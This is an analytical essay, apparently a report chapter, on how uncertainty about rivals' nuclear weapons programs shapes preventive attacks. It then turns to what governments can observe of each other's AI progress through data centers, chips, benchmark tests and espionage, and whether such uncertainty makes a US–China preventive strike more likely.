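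Bas and Coe also found that better monitoring can encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, who argue that transparency deters arming. Monitoring probably has this effect because a government that trusts it can wait longer before attacking a rival's program, which makes the program's early years safer for the rival. Better monitoring might then lead to fewer mistaken wars but more nuclear programs.

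### When doubt protects a rival

A state can also create doubt on purpose. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse to let a big power inspect. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that would like to attack a weak country but will hold back if it thinks the country is armed and its leaders are rational.

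Suppose the opportunist would gain 30 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 100 by attacking an armed one. If there is a 0.25 chance that the country is armed, attacking brings an average loss of 2.5, so the opportunist leaves it alone. The same 0.25 chance was enough to justify an attack in the monitoring example because the attacker there wanted to stop a weapon that was not ready, whereas the opportunist fears facing one that is already usable.

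If doubt is enough to deter an attack, the small power has less need to build the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström therefore find that ambiguity reduces the spread of weapons. But ambiguity does not protect the small power from a hawkish big power, which will attack anyway. It also hides information from the big power, so the big power can make serious mistakes.

They then let the small power send messages that carry no penalty in themselves, such as a boast or a denial. These can help the big power decide when to press for inspections. A small power will choose a tough message that makes inspections more likely only if it gets something in return, so in their model that message must also come with a greater risk that the small power arms.

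Saddam Hussein's position was harder because he had two enemies to consider. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, modelled a country with one enemy that would attack if it looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be building up its strength. Being open about its strength would reassure one enemy but tempt the other to attack, so the country may prefer to keep both uncertain. Whether it should depends on how aggressive each enemy is and how good its intelligence is. Saddam feared Iran more than the United States, so he guarded against Iran, but it was the United States that invaded in 2003.

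### When refusing inspectors leads to an attack

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, assume that an attacker can destroy a rival's bomb with a limited strike and wants to strike only if the rival has one. Striking a rival that has no bomb would damage the attacker's reputation, but the attacker prefers that to letting the rival keep a bomb. Its intelligence agency reports either "bomb" or "no bomb" and is equally accurate whether or not the rival has one.

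The suspected country can avoid an attack by opening its sites to inspectors. Some regimes would lose little by doing this, but others would lose so much face, at home or in front of their enemies, that they would rather be bombed. The attacker cannot tell which kind of regime it faces.

In the example, a regime that badly wants a bomb values keeping one at 1, losing one to an attack at 0, living in peace without one at 0.15, and being attacked without one at 0.1. Nine in ten regimes are the kind that never open their sites, and intelligence reports are right 80 percent of the time.

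The one regime in ten that can accept inspections does so and is safe. All the others refuse, and they build a bomb 82 percent of the time. So even after an intelligence report of "no bomb", there is a 53 percent chance that a regime that refused inspections has one. The attacker always strikes after a report of "bomb", and strikes 37.5 percent of the time after a report of "no bomb". A regime without a bomb may therefore be attacked because it refused inspections, even if the intelligence report was correct.

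Applying the same formulas to other levels of accuracy shows how much intelligence matters:

| | 60% accurate | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the country builds a bomb | 57% | 74% | 6% |
| Chance of an attack | 78% | 73% | 9% |
| Chance of an attack on a country with no bomb | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| Share of attacks that hit a country with no bomb | 35% | 11% | 47% |

Improving intelligence from 60 to 80 percent accuracy hardly reduces the chance of an attack, and it makes the country more likely to build a bomb. The attacker trusts a clean report more and strikes less often after one, so a country that escapes detection is more likely to keep its bomb. Above about 86 percent, the attacker stops striking after a clean report. (The paper gives this threshold as 82 percent, but its formula yields 86.) Building a bomb is then seldom worthwhile, and both bombs and attacks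 become rare. Nearly half of the few remaining attacks are mistakes, because when few countries have a bomb, false alarms are almost as common as true ones.

At 95 percent accuracy, no regime in the example accepts inspections, even if opening its sites would do it little harm. The attacker's spies would probably find an innocent regime innocent anyway, so it has little to gain by proving this itself. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt when intelligence is good. Jelnov and colleagues note that the suspected country benefits when its enemy's intelligence improves, and might even want to leak information to that enemy.

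Their result depends on how badly the regime wants a bomb. If the regime valued peace without a bomb at 0.8 and being attacked without one at 0.3, the attacker would never strike after a clean report, however poor its intelligence was. A later paper by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, considers a regime without a bomb that may want to be attacked because this would win it support at home and abroad. An attacker that meets a refusal must then consider that a strike may be what the regime wants.

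### Why the models disagree

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the opportunist wants to attack a country that has no weapon, so a higher chance that the rival is armed discourages an attack. Jelnov and colleagues' attacker wants to attack a country that does have one, so the same change makes an attack more attractive. Which assumption fits depends on whether the weapon is ready and whether it could survive a strike. A state that hides its work may be in most danger during the early years and safer once its enemies suspect that it has a few usable bombs.

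In 1994, American agencies thought North Korea probably had one or two nuclear bombs, and that suspicion may have helped deter an attack. But the North Korean artillery within range of Seoul was a stronger deterrent, so the crisis is poor evidence that suspicion of a bomb deters attacks.

The models of hidden arming also assume that an attacker knows what to hit. In practice, a government that does not know whether a program exists often does not know where it is either, and this uncertainty can prevent an attack. Suppose poor monitoring leaves a 0.25 chance of a hidden program but also lowers a strike's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3. The probability of a program needed to justify an attack then rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so the attack no longer makes sense.

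American officials were most afraid of Soviet missiles when they could not find them, but an aide drew up a detailed plan for a first strike only after satellites had shown how few there were and where. Not knowing where a rival's weapons are is less of an obstacle when the attacker can invade, as the United States did in Iraq, because an army can occupy a country first and search it afterwards.

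Uncertainty is most likely to lead to a preventive attack when a powerful state thinks it can stop a rival's program without knowing much about it, and when the rival has no way to hit back. Both conditions held for Iraq in 2003, but neither held for China in 1964, when American planners doubted they had found all its nuclear sites and feared it would retaliate against Taiwan.

### What the record of attacks shows

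The main statistical study is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010). It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes some lesser-known cases in which states considered attacking another state's nuclear facilities. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1967 crisis. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected apparent preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack a plant there. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi once approved a raid that was called off at the last minute. Most of the attacks that states carried out took place during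 wars, including the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a rival when they had fought it before, when it was highly autocratic, and when its foreign policy interests were very different from their own. They think all three make a rival's bomb seem more threatening. In the decision rule, a greater threat means a higher estimate of the harm or of the chance that the rival would use its weapon.

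In 2020 another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result for past violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict is clearly associated with attacks or plans for them, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The rerun confirms that the calculation was correct but does not test whether other data would give the same result.

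Fear of retaliation and fear of international condemnation had no clear effect in the study, although both appear repeatedly in the histories. Fuhrmann himself writes that India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean sites partly because of the likely military consequences. The study counts considering an attack as well as carrying one out, so these cases are evidence of a willingness to use force. Fear of the consequences may matter mostly when a government decides whether to carry out its plan, and very few peacetime cases reached that point.

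Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012). They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel against countries it had fought in several wars. Because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than the media implied. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran's facilities were scattered and some might be secret.

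Israel did not attack for another thirteen years. By then it had exchanged direct strikes with Iran in 2024, so the condition missing in 2012 was arguably present. But between early 2024 and June 2025, Israel's military advantage grew much more than the hostility between the two countries. A past war can help identify which states are likely to attack, but it is much less useful for predicting when.

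Sobek, Foster and Robison looked at timing more directly by comparing nuclear weapons programs with the outbreak of armed conflict across many countries. They found that a state faces more conflict as it gets closer to having the bomb. They argue that its opponents try to settle existing disputes by force while they still have the advantage. This supports the idea of a preventive motive, but a rival can get closer to a bomb without its enemies knowing, so the result does not show how they would react to uncertainty.

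Fuhrmann and Kreps report no factor that measures the quality of the attacker's evidence. Bas and Coe came closer by examining how far each program had progressed and what intelligence agencies estimated at the time. Contrary to earlier studies, they found that together these explained the course of most confrontations between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. That is the best evidence so far that intelligence affects these decisions. But an estimate of how close a rival is to a bomb doesn't measure how well the sources support that estimate. Bush held back from bombing Syria in 2007 partly because his agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program.

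### Leaders' prior beliefs

Two leaders can read the same intelligence and reach opposite decisions. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark traces the difference to beliefs they formed before taking office. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, summarises her argument that leaders will rule out force only if they believe both that nuclear weapons generally make states more cautious and that this particular rival can be deterred. Other leaders will at least ask their officials to study an attack.

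Whitlark mainly compares Kennedy and Johnson, who faced the same Chinese nuclear program, with much the same intelligence, within about a year of each other. Kennedy had long worried about accidental nuclear war and about one country's bomb leading others to build their own, and he did not trust deterrence to work against Mao. He ordered studies of military action. Johnson had thought less about the subject, trusted deterrence more, and let the Chinese test go ahead. In *All Options on the Table* (2021), Whitlark extends the argument to other American presidents and to Israeli prime ministers, and concludes that leaders' outlooks matter more than the institutions around them.

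Begin and Peres, who disagreed about bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, offer a similar comparison.

Volpe found weaknesses in Whitlark's account of the Johnson case. Johnson already had Kennedy's studies, so he did not need to order new ones, and he may simply have decided that it was too late to stop China. After the Chinese test, he appointed a committee that considered an attack, but Whitlark does not count this because the committee's members were outside the government.

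Few American officials have been relaxed about the spread of nuclear weapons, especially since the Cold War, yet preventive attacks are rare. Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, both known for their pessimism, served in the first Bush administration when it kept force against North Korea out of its discussions. Their beliefs did not lead to an attack plan, perhaps because officials feared that even talking about one would damage their diplomacy.

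Whitlark also lists George W. Bush as not having considered force against Syria, although he wrote in his memoir that he had. She counts leaders as having considered force only if they involved the security services and asked for feasibility studies, so the two accounts may be compatible. But with so few cases, reclassifying one president could change the result.

Beliefs a leader formed years earlier also cannot easily explain a quick change of mind. In April 2025 Trump declined to help Israel attack Iran because he still hoped for a deal, but two months later he sent American aircraft to bomb Fordow. By then, talks had stalled, Iran had enriched more uranium, and Israel had started a war that was going well. His beliefs about nuclear weapons had probably changed less than his view of what the United States stood to lose by attacking.

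Prior beliefs are likely to matter most when the evidence is weak. Suppose one leader starts out 90 percent sure that a rival is building a bomb, and another starts out 10 percent sure. If a spy brings photographs of the warhead, both will end up nearly certain. But a vague report that is only twice as likely to appear if the program exists as if it doesn't would raise the first leader's estimate to about 95 percent and the second's to about 18 percent. At the 20 percent threshold, only the first leader would attack, and would have done so without the report.

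### Too few cases and missing records

Even a perfect measure of evidence quality might not settle the question. Suppose researchers compared ten programs that outsiders could monitor well with ten that they could not, and found one attack in the first group and three in the second. This would be only weak support for Debs and Monteiro, because if monitoring made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 58 percent of the time.

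If good monitoring and a believable threat persuade a government not to arm, there is no program or attack to record, so some of the most useful cases are missing from the record. The cases that remain are those in which deterrence failed or nobody tried it.

Researchers can count an attack that a government considered and rejected only if someone kept a record and later released it. American archives supply many of these cases because the United States declassifies many of its files, though sometimes with redactions. The Soviet, Chinese and Israeli governments have released far less. A prime minister who read a doubtful report, briefly considered an attack and decided against it may have left no record, even though such decisions would show whether doubt restrains leaders.

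## What can one state observe of another's progress in AI?

AI programs give foreign governments physical things to look for, as nuclear programs did with their reactors and enrichment plants. A company trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips, and it then needs more chips to run the finished model for users. The largest data centers that house these chips draw as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can estimate a country's chips and computing capacity fairly well, but they have much more trouble finding out what its researchers have achieved with them.

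Most of the public evidence concerns what Americans can see of China. Much less is public about what Chinese intelligence knows of American work.

### Data centers and power use

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI data centers using satellite images, building permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, researchers look for large buildings with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much power the computers can draw. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs gives a rough number of chips.

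At a Google site in Omaha, researchers estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook the type of cooling unit and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They think that about 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI's database now covers 99 data centers, whose computers can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database included 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage of China is thinner. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. A government with its own spy satellites should be able to find more.

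Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined its nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone had so few cooling towers that they probably do not hold powerful AI chips, but four others had plenty. To tell whether these four were running, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured blurs that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Epoch AI, in its timeline of the site, *Huawei Horinger*, also treats parked cars as a sign of activity.

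Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the buildings were running by August 2026, with about 113,000 Huawei chips. Because chips differ in performance, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same work. Horinger's estimated total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the figure for Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate's 90 percent range ran from 36,000 to 141,000, almost a fourfold spread. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's database now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger's total at less than 6 percent of that figure.

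A data center that is training a new model looks much the same in satellite images as one that is answering customers' questions, and Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is renting the machines.

Electricity use might reveal a little more. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use swings up and down. Someone with access to local grid data could in principle recognise the pattern. But these swings can also damage power equipment, and *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes ways to smooth them, including batteries and filler calculations. Smoothing them to protect the grid would also hide the training from spies.

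A state could conceal compute by spreading it over many sites of less than 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI says it may miss, or by using buildings without obvious external cooling. Amazon already has some of these buildings, and one can house tens of thousands of chips. Hiding the biggest sites would be much harder. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they are too large and give off too much heat for a state to bury easily.

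### Chip production and smuggling

Analysts can also estimate a country's compute from the chips its companies make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the number of chips by their performance and found that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as its American competitor Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. A calculation like this gives an intelligence agency an upper limit that holds even if the agency has missed a lot of smuggling.

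But the limit applies only to Huawei's own chips. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). They can also legally rent chips in foreign data centers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys but do not know how many it rents, because cloud providers do not publish the figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends requiring those providers to identify their customers. Until they do, a Chinese company could train a model in a foreign data center that observers of China would not think to photograph.

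Production figures do not show where the chips went. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger holds only about 11 percent of the newer type.

Even when a company announces a finished model, outsiders may not know which chips it used. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised it for Huawei chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had been used for some of the training, but Huawei did not say which stage. The first stage needs far more compute than the later ones, so if Huawei chips can handle it, American limits on chip exports constrain China less than Washington hopes. They may not be able to, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software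 for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs. A chip's published specifications may therefore overstate how useful it is for training.

### Released models

A rival's released models are the most direct evidence of what it can do. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with enough chips can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and test it as often as they like.

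The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, which it had committed to in advance (CAISI, 2026). Two were private. Private questions are a better guide to real ability because a developer may have trained its model on public ones, deliberately or by accident. On one set of high school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 got 97 percent right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

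CAISI combined the results using a method from exam statistics that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 can solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of only two months.

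Other testers have also estimated the lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model. Import AI (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Epoch AI bases its figures on an index that combines many benchmarks.

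| Who estimated | What they compared with leading US or closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
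| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (4–14) |

So two careful testers can differ by a factor of two on roughly the same models in the same spring. CAISI also works for a government that wants American companies to win. When NIST, its parent agency, announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear "that American AI dominates". But CAISI reproduced some of DeepSeek's own scores, and anyone who distrusts its results can download the same weights and repeat the public tests.

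A model may be more capable than a test shows, because the testers may not know how to get its best performance. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics before CAISI added instructions that the model's developer, Z.ai, had recommended.

A model is harder to test when its developer has not published the weights. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American and British testers could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They based its overall hacking score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the margin of error was wider than for other models.

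Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and such models may matter most because they can speed up the company's own research before it releases anything. A 2026 forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compared estimates of that gap with and without unreleased models. Based on release dates, the gap looked shorter than two months. But Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos, in February, while Moonshot had probably released its latest model within weeks of finishing it. Counting Mythos raised the estimated gap to about six months. That figure relies on a guess about Moonshot, which may also have had an unreleased model.

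China learns less from American releases than the United States learns from Chinese ones. Chinese companies publish their models' weights, but the leading American companies keep theirs private, so a foreign tester has to use the public version with its safeguards on. CAISI tests American models with some of those safeguards off. Chinese companies could end the American advantage at any time if they stopped publishing weights.

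### Publications, hiring and espionage

States can also learn about a company from its research papers and the people it employs. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the author lists of DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half of the researchers had never studied or worked outside China. American officials who assumed that China depended on foreign training could have learned otherwise from public documents. Job advertisements show which skills a company wants, but not whether its projects are succeeding.

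A sudden halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. A similar halt would be weak evidence in AI, because companies also keep their methods secret from competitors. American AI companies already publish little about how they train their best models.

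Spies could learn about unreleased models and leaders' plans, which satellites cannot photograph. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that such spying is easier for China than for the United States. Security at American AI companies was very lax when he wrote, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that watches its citizens far more closely than the US government watches Americans.

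Arnold expects a leading state to spread false information that makes it look less advanced, so that nobody sabotages its work. Its companies have an incentive to look more advanced, because they want customers and investors, as DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks suggests. An intelligence agency might therefore receive both understated and exaggerated reports from the same country at the same time.

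### Why compute is a weakening proxy

Compute is the easiest thing to observe, but it is becoming a less reliable measure of capability because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that yield more capability from the same compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

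That range makes long forecasts very uncertain. Suppose two countries each train models at a single site, and one site has 14 times the compute of the other, about the ratio that Cottier and Bye found between Colossus 2 and Horinger. With a halving time of eight months, the smaller site would need about 30 months to match what the larger one can do today. It would need about 19 months if the halving time were five months, and about 53 months if it were 14 months.

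Chinese models have in fact trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The comparison is rough, because companies trained today's models at older, smaller sites, and Chinese companies use far more than one data center. Chinese companies can also catch up through distillation, in which a company collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Satellites would not detect this. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of exchanges.

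There is also evidence that a rival with little compute gains less from better algorithms than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the improvement since 2012 came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and that progress for small models had been much slower. If that still holds, a country with few chips cannot rely on better algorithms to make up for the shortage, and its compute remains a useful guide to what it can do.

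The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate doesn't cover training, so it doesn't show how large a data center a rival needs to build a new model. But lower running costs affect how widely a rival could use a model it already has. If the whole saving came from needing less compute, a site that can run 1,000 AI workers today could run 13,000 equally capable ones a year from now, without any new construction visible by satellite. The real increase would be smaller, because some of the saving comes from cheaper chips and lower prices.

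Power is also becoming a poorer measure of compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since 2024, while the record for compute has doubled every 7 months. At those rates, each megawatt at the largest sites supports about 40 percent more compute every year.

### Surprise in 2025, alarm in 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on difficult reasoning problems. It cost much less to develop and needed much less infrastructure, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Investors were so alarmed that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, according to a report in *The Cipher Brief* cited by Arnold. The report inferred that American intelligence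 agencies had not warned them about what DeepSeek could do.

In December 2024, DeepSeek had published the model on which it built R1, along with a paper that described its methods and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. American officials had missed this public evidence, much as CIA analysts dismissed the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld in 1947 because they did not fit what the analysts believed about Soviet resources.

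Many people then overcorrected by treating $5.6 million as the cost of the whole project, although the paper stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025, it found that they trailed American models in performance and cost.

Something similar happened when Kimi K3 was released in July 2026. Axios wrote the next day that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. State of AI noted that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 had also concluded that the gap had effectively closed.

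A week after the release, the American and British testers published their results. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In the test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

But those who said China had caught up were partly right. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model came second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 at office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, scoring 1,543 to Fable 5's 1,574. The tasks were private, so Moonshot is unlikely to have trained on them. A government that feared cyberattacks and one that feared economic competition could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same model.

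By November opinion had swung back. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported results from Artificial Analysis suggesting that Chinese open-weight models were weaker than earlier estimates. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. In a joint report that month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, test scores overstate what Chinese companies could achieve on their own. The scores still measure what the models can do, and an ability to break into networks is just as dangerous if it was copied.

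Within two years, Western observers both underestimated and overestimated Chinese AI, and each time they were judging models anyone could use. Their errors about a secret program could be much larger.

### How AI differs from a nuclear program

A nuclear bomb needs a known amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors could measure Iran's stock precisely until June 2025. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI, but nobody knows how much of it a dangerous model requires, and the amount keeps falling. Estimates of the compute at a single site can also differ by a factor of four, as they do for Horinger.

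Finished models are harder to count than uranium because they are easy to copy. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fit on a portable drive, and an inspector who found one copy could not tell how many others existed.

AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test explosion, which other countries can detect from abroad, as the United States did with China's in 1964. A company can test a new model in an ordinary data center without producing any signal that reaches another country. Rival states may learn of a breakthrough only when the company announces it or uses it against them.

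Analysts can calculate a breakout time because they agree on what counts as weapons-grade uranium. AI has no agreed threshold, so they cannot make the same calculation for a rival's AI program. Many companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Experts disagree about which tasks count and how well a system must perform them, so some might say a rival had AGI while others said it was years away.

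AI is also unusually dual-use. Inspectors at Natanz could ask why Iran needed uranium enriched to 60 percent, which has few civilian uses. But a model that is good at finding flaws in software is valuable to any company that wants to fix its own code.

AI is easier to assess than nuclear weapons in one respect. When Chinese companies publish their models' weights, rivals can download the models and test them, which no nuclear power has ever allowed with its bombs.

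### Can states see enough to deter one another?

Arnold's article criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that states should deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The threat works only if each state can tell when the other is making such a bid, and Arnold thinks they often could not. He argues that observers who focus on chips, compute and data centers would miss advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data. Spy agencies would also have to follow many companies, some with several sites each.

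He thinks speed makes this worse. A company might achieve a breakthrough and put it to use before foreign analysts understood what had happened. A state that suspected this would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once, and it might fear that its rival was making the same calculation. More spying would not necessarily ease tensions, because an agency that can watch a rival's research can also steal it.

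Arnold describes how each kind of error might happen. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service, so any sabotage would be a response to a false positive. Or American agencies might fail to notice that a Chinese company had adopted a powerful new model design, and the United States would do nothing until it was too late.

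Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with two others, and Adam Khoja accept much of this. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from developing very advanced AI and would exist with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM against doing nothing. It does not answer Arnold's factual claim, because if states cannot see a bid for dominance, they cannot reliably punish one, whatever the cause.

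They most want to deter AI research that runs with no human involvement, because each generation of AI could then quickly design a better one. They write that most projections put superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, months to years after such research begins. Rivals would then have time to react.

But they would have that time only if they noticed the start. A company could hand its research over to AI in a data center it already owns, on chips already running, without any change visible from outside. To find out, a rival would probably need a source inside the company or inspections the other government had agreed to. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend such inspections, though they do not expect states to rush into them without a strong reason.

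## Would uncertainty about AI raise or lower the risk of a preventive attack?

If a company can hand its research over to AI without any visible change, a rival government will have to guess how close that company is to AGI. Some analysts expect a frightened government to assume the worst and attack. Others expect it to hold back, because few leaders would fight a nuclear power over a threat they cannot confirm. For the United States and China, restraint looks more likely for now, because an open attack could start a nuclear war and neither government seems to expect the other's AI to defeat it suddenly and totally. A government that came to expect such a defeat might attack on weak evidence.

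### The danger of a long wait

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on whether slow or fast progress is the greater danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries most about the years before AGI arrives. She starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes other states feel less safe. If they cannot tell whether a new capability is for attack or defense, they assume the worst, and striking early can seem safer than facing a stronger enemy later. AI makes the dilemma worse because much of the progress is hidden and private companies make many of the decisions. The longer the period before AGI lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge one another.

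Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. She thinks faster progress would be safer if rivals could follow it through published test results, computing capacity and similar signs. She also expects AGI to help leaders understand one another by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

Her historical example is the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through repeated crises. That period supports only part of her argument, because Kaysen drew up his plan for a limited first strike after satellites had removed much of the doubt about Soviet forces.

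A shorter period of uncertainty is safer only if the risk in each year stays about the same. Suppose the chance of a preventive attack is 2 percent in each year of uncertainty. The total risk would be about 10 percent over five years and 33 percent over 20 years. But if racing to finish in five years raised the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total would be about 34 percent, roughly the same as over the 20-year period.

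Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that speed is dangerous in itself. Companies that compete to be first cut corners on safety. He points out that by 2025 leading companies were giving outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Governments would be under similar pressure. During the Cold War the superpowers had years to work out how to deter each other and to set up hotlines, but AI could change the military situation within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel that it had to strike before it could check. (Brundage calls this preemptive war, but by the definitions used here it would be preventive.)

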